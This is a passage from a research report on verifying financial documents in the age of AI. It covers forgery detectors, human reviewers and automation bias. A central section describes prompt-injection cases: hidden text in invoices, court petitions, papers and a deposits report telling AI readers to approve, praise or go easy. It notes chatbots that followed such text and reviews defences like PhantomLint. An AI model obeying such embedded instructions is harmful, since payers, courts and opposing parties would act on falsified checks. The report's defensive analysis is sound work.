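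More varied training data might help. Qu (2026) argues in *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* that existing datasets are too narrow to train a robust detector, since they may cover a single type of image, a single language or only a few generators. Even a broad dataset will lack examples from next year's generators, so a payer can't count on a detector performing as well as it did in testing.

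Fully AI-generated documents may be easier to detect when the genuine ones are hard to manufacture. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* reports that image models reproduce the general look of an identity document but fail on its security features and fine material details. It concludes that people overestimate the risk, particularly where a checking system examines texture and material. This is reassuring for passports but less so for till receipts, which have no security features for a model to get wrong.

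### Checking appearance and meaning together

A detector that looks only at pixels can't detect that the dates on a forged bill make no sense. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also reads the text and that took third place in an international competition. A visual detector first marks suspicious areas. A language model that can read images then discards the areas that seem harmless in context, and a second one looks for contradictions in the text and writes a report.

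The discarding step helped a little. Koltsov and colleagues calculated an overlap score by dividing the area shared by the marked and truly altered regions by the area covered by either. Filtering with the language model raised this score from 0.640 to 0.667, whereas filtering with purely visual models lowered it to 0.611. Including genuine documents in training made a bigger difference. When the visual detector trained only on forgeries, its overlap score on forged images fell from 0.579 to 0.499, probably because it had fewer examples of ordinary documents to learn from. These results come from the competition's own data, which the team also used for training, so they don't show how well the system would detect unfamiliar forgeries.

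*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines visual and logical evidence in a single model. The model lists oddities of both kinds, checks them against each other, and discards the weak ones before giving a verdict. In one example, a baseball card gives a player's batting average as .381, although 135 hits in 480 attempts make .281, a discrepancy that reveals the alteration even if the table looks flawless.

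DocShield had an average F1 of 79.8% on the T-IC13 test, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o. But Zhao and colleagues note that T-IC13 consists mainly of altered photographs of shopfronts and signs. Zeng and colleagues also report gains on altered receipts, which are closer to what a payer receives. They built a dataset of 5,397 images, with written explanations of each forgery, to train and test such models.

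This approach works on the altered hotel bill if $480 conflicts with the room rate. It would help much less with a bill that shows only a total, because a night in a hotel can easily cost $480.

### Watermarks and credentials

A payer can look for deliberately added marks instead of traces of forgery. An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels. A provenance credential is a signed record attached to the file that shows how it was made and edited. Image generator companies can mark their output so that others can recognise it, and a hotel could mark its genuine bills so that later changes show up.

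*VeriOrigin* (2026) tests a watermark for genuine pages on 100 pairs of images from AIForge-Doc. The watermark located the altered areas with an F1 of 0.955, compared with 0.812 for an earlier watermark. But the score dropped to 0.319 after light JPEG compression, which software often applies when saving or sending a picture. Claimants routinely photograph and forward their receipts, which would often damage a watermark this fragile even on genuine receipts.

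Credentials can also disappear innocently. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that taking a screenshot or converting a file can remove them, and that people can run some image models on their own computers, where no company's controls apply. A payer therefore can't treat missing credentials as proof of fraud, or a missing generator's mark as proof that a receipt is genuine.

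An intact credential still wouldn't prove that an expense claim is valid. It might show that a phone's camera took the picture of the hotel bill, but not that the trip was for work. A digital signature from the hotel, or confirmation from its billing office, would at least establish the amount.

### Three loan reviewers and 132 judgements

Professionals who handle financial documents might do better than the detectors. Ren and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. The researchers started with 47 genuine PDFs belonging to one person, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. AI agents created 134 forged files by replacing that person's name, address and account details with those of three fictitious applicants. The agents didn't change any amounts, dates or balances, so checking the arithmetic would not have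 exposed the forgeries.

Each reviewer got one applicant's files and was told to do an ordinary loan review, which included noting any doubts about authenticity. They knew the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files. They returned 132 judgements, marking 115 files as clear, 15 as suspicious, and 2 as having insufficient information.

The researchers then compared each concern with the genuine originals. Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern supported by an actual edit. The other three suspicious judgements were about details that were also in the originals, such as a large transfer from a savings product.

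All 14 supported concerns were about identifiers that didn't match. Editing had accidentally given some applicants more than one version of an account or taxpayer number, and the researchers knowingly left the mistakes in. How often the reviewers noticed the mismatches depended on where the conflicting numbers were.

| Mismatch in the file | Judgements | Supported concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Within one document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
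| Only between documents | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Nobody noticed that account numbers on the bank statements disagreed with those on the payslips. Language models had similar trouble with conflicting figures far apart in a long report. Software that compared every identifier across the files might have flagged many of these mismatches. It could also have raised false alarms, because honest applicants can have several accounts and banks hide different digits when they print account numbers. Ren and colleagues did not measure how many.

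No reviewer correctly identified an edit by its appearance. Some thought the transactions on savings statements looked cropped or the backgrounds inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same features. The original owner's name remained in the bookmarks of some pay stubs, but no reviewer mentioned it, and their PDF viewers may not have displayed the bookmarks.

The study is too small to provide a detection rate for underwriters in general. Each reviewer saw a different set of files, and many files repeated the same mismatch, so the 132 judgements are far from independent. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours. Even three hours would have allowed only about four minutes per file. A lender considering a real loan could also call the bank or the employer. One reviewer reported that the results had been mislabelled and submitted a correction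 that changed 18 judgements from suspicious to clear.

The lack of genuine files is a more serious gap, because without them the study can't show how often these reviewers would have suspected an honest applicant. It also can't compare people with models, because no model reviewed the same files.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) includes genuine documents, and its results suggest that human false alarms can be very common. People who knew to look for AI-generated images wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3% of cases. They often pointed to creases, warped paper or misaligned text, which are normal on a receipt that has been carried in a pocket. The loan reviewers made a similar mistake when they objected to the look of real bank statements. A reviewer who has heard a lot about AI forgeries may start rejecting genuine receipts without catching more fakes.

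Ren and colleagues work for Scam AI, a company that develops detectors for document fraud and releases test data to researchers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that people and existing tools miss forgeries. The results may still be right, and the loan study lists its weaknesses in detail, which suggests that the company wasn't only trying to frighten customers. But Simiao Ren, who led the loan study, also contributed to AIForge-Doc, DocForge-Bench, *When the Forger Is the Judge* and *GPT4o-Receipt* (2026), a dataset and human study of AI-generated receipts, so these five studies are not fully independent of one another. AIGDoc, whose researchers come mainly from Baidu and Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, provides separate evidence that detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar forgeries. The loan result still needs a larger study by researchers without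 a commercial interest.

### Fake receipts and approval thresholds

Most evidence from real claims comes from companies that sell fraud checks. In *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, Gaetano (June 2026) reported that AI had quickly become the most common way to fake an expense receipt. Before that, people generally used templates from dubious websites.

AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, says that AI-generated receipts rose from 0% of the fake receipts its platform flagged in March 2025 to 70.8% in mid-May 2026. It reported 1,471 fakes, averaging about $100 each, or roughly $147,000 in total.

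The 70.8% is a share of detected fakes, so it doesn't show how common fake receipts are. The figures come from one vendor's customers, who may differ from other employers. They also leave out the fakes that the software missed, and there could be many of these if it has the same difficulties as the detectors in the tests. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, since a tool that can't recognise AI-generated receipts will report none. Still, a change from 0% to 70.8% in 14 months is hard to explain by better detection alone.

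Approval thresholds may partly explain the small average. Checking a $40 receipt takes about as long as checking a $4,000 one, so many employers spend their reviewers' time on large claims and let small ones through with little or no checking. If an employer automatically approves anything under $150, an employee who wants an extra $400 could avoid a manager's review by submitting four fake $100 dinner receipts over a couple of months instead of one fake hotel bill.

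AppZen's average fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because most genuine expense claims are for things like meals and taxis, and a fake dinner has to cost about as much as a real one. The distribution of amounts would be more informative. If an employer with a $150 limit received many claims for $140 to $149 and hardly any for $150 to $159, its employees would seem to be deliberately keeping claims under the limit. Even then, some might be splitting up genuine expenses to avoid paperwork. Adding up each person's small claims over several months could show who was keeping claims under the limit most often, but the employer would still have to check whether the dinners took place.

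There may still be a reason for a threshold even if a model could read every small receipt cheaply, because someone has to follow up the flags. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 receipts for about $100 each, 1% of them fake, and its detector does as well as DDA did on redrawn documents. The detector would catch 59 fakes, worth $5,900, and wrongly flag 495 genuine receipts. At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer would spend about 92 hours on all 554 flags and prevent about $64 of fraud per hour.

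## Instructions hidden in documents to influence the model

An embedded instruction is meant to change what the model does with the rest of the document. It may contain no information about the transaction, whereas honest errors, disguised misstatements and forgeries all give the payer false information.

### How a model mistakes text for an instruction

When a payer uses a language model to check an invoice, the payer's software sends the model the request and the invoice text together. Ordinary accounting software stores the supplier's description of the goods without carrying out anything written there. A language model has learned to follow instructions in plain language, so it may also follow instructions written in the invoice. Marking where the document begins and training the model to obey only the payer reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto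 como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance from an advisory centre for the state courts of Minas Gerais in Brazil, traces the problem to models' inability to tell the system's instructions from the data they receive.

Suppose the chair supplier delivers 36 chairs, bills for 40, and adds a line to the invoice asking any AI that reads it to report a full match. If the model follows that instruction, it clears the invoice. The receiving report still shows 36 chairs, so a clerk who compared the documents would find the difference, and the same model might too if someone deleted the line first.

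A forger billing for 40 chairs would need a fake receiving report, which the warehouse's own copy could expose. A hidden instruction to the model makes no claim about the chairs, so no outside record can contradict it. The forger could also put the same line on every invoice to every customer. But the instruction works only if a model reads the invoice and obeys. A hidden message to the payer's software also looks deliberate, so it is harder to explain as a typing error than a wrong quantity would be.

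### Favourable wording and hidden facts

The supplier might also write, in ordinary type, that it has delivered on time for 20 years and takes great care over quality. This could make a model more lenient, as it might a person. But these claims are about the supplier, whereas an embedded instruction is about how the checker should do its job. The payer can check or discount the claims, and they would make sense in a letter to a human.

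Models seem to respond to reassuring content, as some did to an auditor's good reputation in the test on Japanese annual reports. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) cites a workshop paper whose title claims that authors can game AI peer review through presentation alone. Defences against hidden text don't help here, because this content is visible. Asking the model whether the quantities match, instead of whether the invoice looks acceptable, probably helps, because a warm tone has less effect on the answer.

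Some hidden text contains false claims instead of instructions. *AI Prompt Injections*, an article for employers by the US law firm Mintz, cites a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which had hidden text meant for screening software. More than 90% of those cases involved material such as invented skills and jobs, so fewer than one résumé in 1,000 contained instructions for the software. A hidden false claim is closer to a forgery that only the model sees, and a payer can check it against outside records like any other claim.

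### Court filings

Courts provide some of the best-documented cases, because judges give reasons when they punish someone. On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to AI systems in a petition in an employment claim. The instruction, in white type on a white background, told any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents.

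According to Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026), the judge was reviewing the petition with Galileu, an AI tool for Brazilian courts, when the tool detected the hidden text, raised an alert and blocked it. The court found that the lawyers meant to make an AI used by the court or the other side produce a superficial response or a biased draft judgment. It fined them 10% of the claim's value, about $16,000. Tavares reported in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026) that the lawyers rejected the fine and said they wanted to protect their client from AI.

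The hidden line probably had no effect on the outcome, because there was no defence for an AI to weaken. According to an article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso, the employer never filed one, and the court upheld part of the claim on that basis.

Tavares describes two more cases, both involving claims against banks. In São Paulo, a lawyer's 2025 petition contained text asking any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief. The court noticed it only in 2026, through what it called supervised use of its own AI tools, and a judge demanded an explanation in May. The law firm said that many people work on its petitions and that it was investigating where the text came from. In Minas Gerais, the bank's lawyers found a command on all 20 pages of an appeal, asking for summaries that favoured the claimant. They reported it to the court, and the judge fined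 the lawyer responsible R$8,100 (roughly $1,500).

Brazil's highest courts have found hidden commands in filings too. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reported that a Supreme Court justice had fined a lawyer R$5,000. According to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, it was that court's first such case, and the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reported that by November the Superior Court of Justice, which handles most other federal appeals, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Without the number of filings the court searched, this figure doesn't show how common the practice is.

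In what may be the first US case, a judge withdrew a plaintiff's right to file electronically after he hid instructions to rule in his favour. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) quotes the judge calling it "serious litigation abuse". Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that strange white spaces in the text revealed the instructions. A careful human reader can therefore sometimes notice hidden text without special software, but the São Paulo petition shows that it can remain in a file for months.

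### Research papers and a report on bank deposits

Peer reviewers advise journals and conferences on which papers to accept, and some use AI to help write their reviews. In July 2025, Lin identified 18 publicly posted papers with hidden instructions for AI models (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Ten told the model to write a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three gave it a detailed outline of the review. Lin found the papers by searching the web for likely phrases, following a report by the newspaper *Nikkei Asia*. This search would miss any paper whose authors had removed the instruction before posting it.

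One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who break a ban on using AI. Lin points out that a real trap doesn't need to ask for praise. In a separate search, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found a paper with a more convincing trap, which asked an AI reviewer to include a particular phrase and change nothing else in the review. So a payer that finds a hidden instruction should read it before deciding what its author wanted.

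Seven of the 18 papers contained the same sentence, which suggests that authors were copying one another. Lawyers may also be copying one another. The sentence in the São Paulo petition also appears in CIJMG's guidance, which is dated two weeks before the judge's order. However, both may come from the same filing.

It's unclear how often such instructions work. Lin cites an experiment in which manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in an informal test by Lin, hidden prompts had no effect when Lin explicitly asked the model for criticism. This is slight evidence for asking a model that checks documents before payments to look for discrepancies rather than to confirm that everything is fine.

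RWA.io published a report on tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits in the form of digital tokens. Two pages contained invisible text instructing AI systems to present the company as the leading platform and credit its data. Turrin recounts in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* that Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at a Korean payments institute, noticed the text after converting the report to plain text for a database. RWA.io said it didn't know about the hidden text. Its chief executive accepted responsibility and was trying to find the source. Turrin suspects that someone hired to edit or format the report added it.

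Turrin gave the report to four chatbots and asked which platform it recommended. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io. Claude did too, but warned that the file contained hidden instructions, while Gemini named something else. Turrin concludes that the hidden text fooled two of the four. That may be right, but he wrote the question to match the hidden text and didn't test a copy of the report without it. RWA.io published the report, so a chatbot might well have named it anyway.

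A supplier could be in the same position if an outside designer made its invoice template. The payer should hold the payment and ask about the text, but shouldn't assume that the supplier put it there.

### No confirmed payment after a manipulated check

No publicly confirmed case appears to exist in which an embedded instruction made a model approve a document and the payer then sent the money. The closest is an invoice fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security reported in October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes messages to financial controllers with fake invoices for about $88,000. The senders posed as company founders or chief executives, offered a discount that would soon expire, and included hidden text for AI agents that read email. Trent doesn't mention anyone paying. Even if someone did, it might have been because the message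 fooled the human reader, not because of the hidden text.

AI agents have also come across hidden instructions on websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found instructions on sites meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident database, mentions financial losses, but its summary is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence. The agents in both reports were browsing the web, not checking a claimant's document. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) counted only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

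The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, since criminals usually repeat methods that make money. But when a hidden instruction works, the cleared invoice looks like any other, and a company that discovered the instruction would have little reason to publicise it. The court cases were discovered partly because an opponent or a judge had reason to read the same document.

### Comparing visible text with extracted text

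A hidden instruction has to be in the text that the model receives but not in what a person sees, so software can look for a difference between the two. Murray's program, PhantomLint, does this in four steps:

1. It extracts the text from the file and looks for passages that resemble known instructions to AI.
2. For each suspicious passage, it makes an image of that small part of the page.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into text, on the image.
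4. It compares the results and reports any suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image.

PhantomLint works without information about how someone hid the text. In Murray's tests, it detected hidden prompts in all 26 artificial documents and all 113 real ones, mostly résumés and research papers. On 3,257 papers accepted by a leading AI conference, it raised three alarms, all false, a rate of about 0.09%. Checking a conference paper took an average of 68 seconds on a laptop.

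The perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it looks because Murray collected them largely by searching for familiar phrases, and PhantomLint's first step looks for similar phrases. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them from the final versions, or PhantomLint may have missed them. Murray doesn't establish which.

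If one invoice in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction, a slightly higher rate than in résumés, a payer with 10,000 invoices would have 10 that did. At Murray's rates, PhantomLint would find all 10 and wrongly flag about nine others, so about half of its flags would be correct. Most detectors of fraud and forgery do far worse when faults are this rare. A reviewer could also settle each flag quickly by reading the hidden text.

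PhantomLint ignores visible instructions by design, and it isn't meant to catch hidden false facts, which don't read like commands. A payer could compare all the text instead of just the suspicious passages, but any OCR mistake could then cause a false alarm, and OCR mistakes caused all three of Murray's false alarms. The payer could also convert each page to an image and give the model only the image, so that it and a person work from the same page. Visible instructions would still reach the model, and the payer would need to keep the original file for forgery checks.

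Detectors can also check visible and hidden text for instructions. Murray cites a 2025 paper by Yulin Chen and colleagues, who found that models trained to do this on a particular type of document performed acceptably. A payer would presumably need a model trained on invoices or loan files.

### Instructions to ignore instructions

CIJMG's May 2026 guidance includes a prompt for judges that tells the model to ignore commands either side has put in the file, quote any it finds, and report whether it obeyed them. In July, the courts of another state, Acre, adopted the guidance along with a security protocol from a federal court (Tribunal de Justiça do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

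Such a prompt costs nothing, and Claude's warning to Turrin shows that models can report hidden text. But the model receives the prompt and the hidden instruction as part of the same text, and a model that has obeyed an instruction can't be relied on to report whether it did so. The guidance includes no test results.

The prompt also conflicts with the rest of the guidance, where the centre says judges must never let AI weigh evidence or decide a case. If the model finds a hidden command, the prompt has it draft a section condemning the party responsible and setting the maximum fine. A false alarm would put an accusation of misconduct in front of the judge. A payer would do better to have the model quote the suspicious text and let a person decide whether to make an accusation.

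The centre suggests the courts' AI committee consider filters that remove hidden text, and a second model that checks the first one's results. The same hidden instruction could influence both models if both read the document, but a second model that reads only the first one's answer can't detect what that answer left out.

### Separating reading from decisions

Another defence is to limit what a hidden instruction can change, on the assumption that some will work. In an example from Agentic CPA's *Sandboxing the Inbox*, a blog post on AI in accounting, a model with no access to payments or supplier records reads an invoice and returns only the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. A second system decides what to do from these fields and never receives the invoice itself.

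For the chairs, the reading model would return a quantity of 40, a unit price of $250 and a total of $10,000. An ordinary program would reject anything in those fields that wasn't a number, then compare the numbers with those in the order and the receiving report. The supplier's request for a full match would have no field to go in, and the program would find that 40 doesn't equal 36. The payer should have the model read each document separately, because an instruction in the invoice could otherwise change how the model reads the receiving report.

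The blog post describes the added difficulty for an attacker as "orders of magnitude" but gives no measurement. The reading model could still return a wrong amount, and a free-text field such as the description of the goods could carry an instruction to the next model. Strict fields would also leave out details such as the line describing the chairs as refurbished.

This defence suits invoices better than loan files or progress reports, where the checker has to judge the prose. CIJMG recommends limiting models to tasks such as extraction and summaries, but a summary is also prose, and hidden instructions could slant it. The lawyer in the Minas Gerais case was trying to influence summaries, and a judge who read only a slanted summary could reach the wrong decision even if the model made no decision.

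### A reader that cannot pay

The reading model should also have no power to send money or change a supplier's bank details. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, by Eftsure, which sells payment protection, describes what could happen if it did. An agent processes a week's invoices and treats a note in one as an instruction to change a bank account. The permission check passes because the agent is allowed to make such changes, and the first warning comes when the real supplier asks for its money. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted system to act for them.

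The payer can prevent this by giving the model that reads the documents no login for the payment system or the supplier records. A separate program then pays only accounts already on file, and a person has to approve any change to those accounts. Mintz similarly advises employers to give AI tools only the access they need and to require confirmation before sensitive actions.

This restriction works even against wording that nobody has seen before because, unlike a detector, it doesn't depend on recognising the instruction. But it protects the payer only from actions the model might take directly. If the hidden line causes the model to report that all 40 chairs arrived, and the approver relies on that report, the money goes to the right account but the payer still loses $1,000.

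## How an AI clearance changes human review

An approver who receives a cleared invoice for 40 chairs can still open the receiving report and see that only 36 arrived. But approvers may read a file less closely because a model has already checked it. If so, a payer that adds a model loses some of the protection its approvers used to provide.

### Lower risk, trust and responsibility

A cleared file is less likely to be faulty, so reading it closely is worth less. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 invoices were faulty, but only 2 of the 83 cleared ones were. Suppose a close reading costs $15 in approver time and catches half of all faults, and each fault costs the payer $1,000. Reading an unchecked invoice then saves $50 on average, while reading a cleared one saves about $12, less than the $15 it costs. It is therefore reasonable for an approver to skim the cleared invoices, and saving that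 time is presumably one reason the payer bought the model.

The approver may also overestimate the model. Suppose each fault costs $5,000 and the model catches 80% of faults. A close reading of a cleared invoice then saves about $60, well above its $15 cost. But an approver who believes a vendor's claim of 99% recall would estimate the saving at about $3 and skim the invoice. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result without enough independent checking. Skimming is a bias only if a closer reading would have been worth the effort.

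Finally, the approver may feel that finding the fault was the model's job. Even someone who thinks the model is mediocre may sign, because the file has already been checked and a missed fault would look like the checker's failure. The same can happen when a colleague did the earlier check.

Approvers who skim for any of these reasons look much the same to an observer, but a payer would respond differently to each reason. For example, better information about the errors the model misses might correct misplaced trust, but it would do little to change the behavior of an approver who thinks those errors are someone else's responsibility.

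### A worker with no biases

Economic models can show how far diligence would fall through self-interest alone. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. More effort finds more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. If the worker hands over every task, the chance of a correct result is

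*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × φ × *p*ᵥ

where *p*ₐ is the AI's success rate, *p*ᵥ is the worker's own, and φ is the share of the AI's errors that the worker finds.

In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer. For a worker of medium efficiency, doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort. If that worker is also poor at spotting the AI's errors, the worker's best choice is to hand the whole task to the AI without verifying its work. The success rate then drops by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 points but saves 2.5 in effort. The employer loses 2.6 points and gets back only 0.75 through lower labour costs.

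The employer is worse off even though the worker has made no mistake, because the worker bears all of the effort but only part of the loss from a failure. An approver who never hears about wrong payments is in a similar position.

A small improvement in the AI can also cause an abrupt change. In the model, a worker who gains by handing over one task gains by handing over all of them, so the worker can go from doing every task by hand to doing none. The change would probably be more gradual across a real department, because approvers differ from one another. If the AI were more accurate than the worker, handing over the work would raise the success rate even without verification, though some verification would raise it further.

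An employer could pay people to stay alert, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. If a reviewer finds every fault and needs $5 to make a close reading worthwhile, the bonus per fault must be at least $50 when one file in 10 is faulty and $5,000 when one in 1,000 is. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their work written partly by AI. A firm might reasonably respond by choosing a less reliable AI, or by dropping the human review and accepting some failures.

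The same work favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people can then concentrate on the tasks it does badly. Payers already know some of the problems a model is likely to miss, such as omissions and conflicts between distant pages. An approver told to check only for those would have a shorter and more worthwhile job than one told to check everything again.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

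In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when the AI is better. In his model, a reviewer reads closely only when the AI leaves enough doubt. For example, if the effort of close reading is equivalent to 5% of the value of a right decision, it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is between 5% and 95%. The reviewer would closely read an unchecked invoice with a 10% chance of a fault, but not a cleared one with a 2.4% chance.

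In Dell'Acqua's model, close reading always gives the right answer, so any imperfect AI that leads people to stop reading makes decisions worse. He acknowledges that this is a simplification. If readers sometimes make mistakes, he expects decisions to get worse and then better as the AI improves.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to select candidates on mathematical ability alone. He could mark their answers because the applications came from a survey that had tested people's skills. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or always right, and he told them which accuracy to expect. They practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

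Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate were less accurate themselves than those given one that was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters, apparently because they had more to add when they thought for themselves.

The AI was a conventional prediction program, not a language model. It's also unclear how much of the lost effort was due to bias. The recruiters knew their AI's accuracy and could earn a bonus of at most $20, so some may have decided that extra effort wasn't worth it. An official who is personally liable for a wrong payment has much more to lose. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard advises leaders to consider whether employees stay alert, not just how the AI performs on technical benchmarks.

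### Auditors who inherit a test

Auditors often use tests that a colleague or a central team built. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) studied whether using an inherited test changes how auditors respond to a fraud warning. They gave 173 Dutch auditors, with an average of 4.5 years' experience, a case about a fictional company whose sales had grown. The auditors had to estimate what the sales should have been and decide whether to do more testing. They were under pressure because the work in the case was about to go over budget and a filing deadline was approaching.

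Most of the auditors received five charts. Four were consistent with the company's growth in sales, while the fifth showed sharp falls in measures such as the number of employees and the size of the premises. This mismatch is a warning sign of fraud, because a company that is selling much more doesn't usually shrink.

The researchers varied where the charts came from. Some auditors planned the charts and made one themselves. Others learned that a colleague, Sam, had made them, and some of these auditors also read a memo about the hours Sam had spent collecting and checking the data. Everyone who received charts got the same final five.

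| Origin of the charts | Wanted more testing | Raised the warning with a manager or the client |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor helped build them | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited from Sam | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The gap between 54% and 26% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 37% and 21% could be. AlphaGalileo's press release on the published version, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, merges the two measures by reporting that the 54% also went to their boss or company management. In the draft, an auditor could ask for more testing without mentioning the warning.

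The memo more than doubled the share who raised the warning. Testing rose from 26% to 34%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although the press release describes it as a substantial improvement. The benefit also appeared only among auditors who scored high on a test of empathy, a finding that needs another study before anyone relies on it.

These results fit a loss of responsibility better than excessive trust. Auditors in every group were about equally likely to notice the mismatch and equally confident in the charts, but the groups differed in what they did next. Those who had helped build the charts also felt more ownership of them, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.6 for those who had inherited them.

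Another group had the same data without charts, and 53% raised the warning, compared with 21% of those who had inherited charts. They opened the raw data more often than the auditors who had helped build the charts and spent 42% longer on it. So a ready-made analysis seems to have made people less likely to report a problem it showed. Each of these groups had only about 35 auditors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

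The study tested charts rather than a language model, and one of the charts pointed to the problem. A clearance implies that there is no problem, and an approver would have to find the four missing chairs before deciding whether to act. The effect of inheriting a clearance could well be larger for that reason, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Sophisticated tools and a supervisor's wishes

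A reviewer's boss may also want fewer queries. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors judged whether a client had overvalued part of its business. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies that made the client's valuation too high. They told some auditors that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and told others that the partner thought them not sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

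Auditors gave too much weight to evidence for the client's figure when they believed the tool was sophisticated and the audit partner wanted less scepticism. The partner's preference didn't have this effect when auditors believed the tool was less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

The researchers suggest that auditors with a sophisticated tool expected the supervisor to think better of them if they reached the conclusion the client preferred, because the tool's reputation made that conclusion easier to defend. A finance department that complains about late payments while praising its advanced new AI could create the same conditions, even if the AI is good. However, the experiment used ordinary analytics software, and the sample was small and came through one researcher's professional contacts.

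Using generative AI might also affect how carefully people do their next task. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments to test this. In both, auditors would either complete a task on a bank's expected loan losses themselves or prompt a generative AI to do it. Junior auditors would then answer questions about their motivation and take a short reasoning test. More senior auditors would then do a different audit task, some of them after an exercise meant to remind them what they enjoy about their work.

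The proposal's hypothesis is that people who hand over a task feel less control, learn less and have less contact with colleagues, and therefore put less effort into later judgements. If so, an approver who spent the morning clicking through AI clearances might be less careful in the afternoon with a loan file the AI hasn't checked. The proposal includes a study design but no results, so it isn't yet evidence that this happens.

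### Who feels responsible

A colleague who clears a document can explain the decision, and can lose a bonus or be fired over it. None of this is true of software, but people may still assign it some of the blame for a mistake.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with 813 managers in finance and human resources. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. The finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were identical, but the researchers told some managers that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, others that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex.

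On average, whether the label named an AI tool or a colleague as the budget's author made no significant difference to how well managers found errors. This is evidence against a strong, general automation bias, but it is limited because the managers were reviewing drafts, knew that their task was to find errors, and had not been told that the documents had already been cleared.

The label did seem to matter to the 23% of surveyed managers who said their companies list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this subgroup, managers who thought the drafts came from ALEX-3 had an F1 score about 7 points lower than the 44% scored by those who thought the drafts came from an AI tool. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI, and were 22 points more likely to ask for another review.

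The evidence for this result is weaker than for the average one. The subgroup probably had only about 60 managers under each label. The public part of the trial's registration (Bedard 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) doesn't mention the subgroup, though the full analysis plan isn't public. Companies that put AI on their charts are also larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' use of AI didn't explain the pattern, but other differences might.

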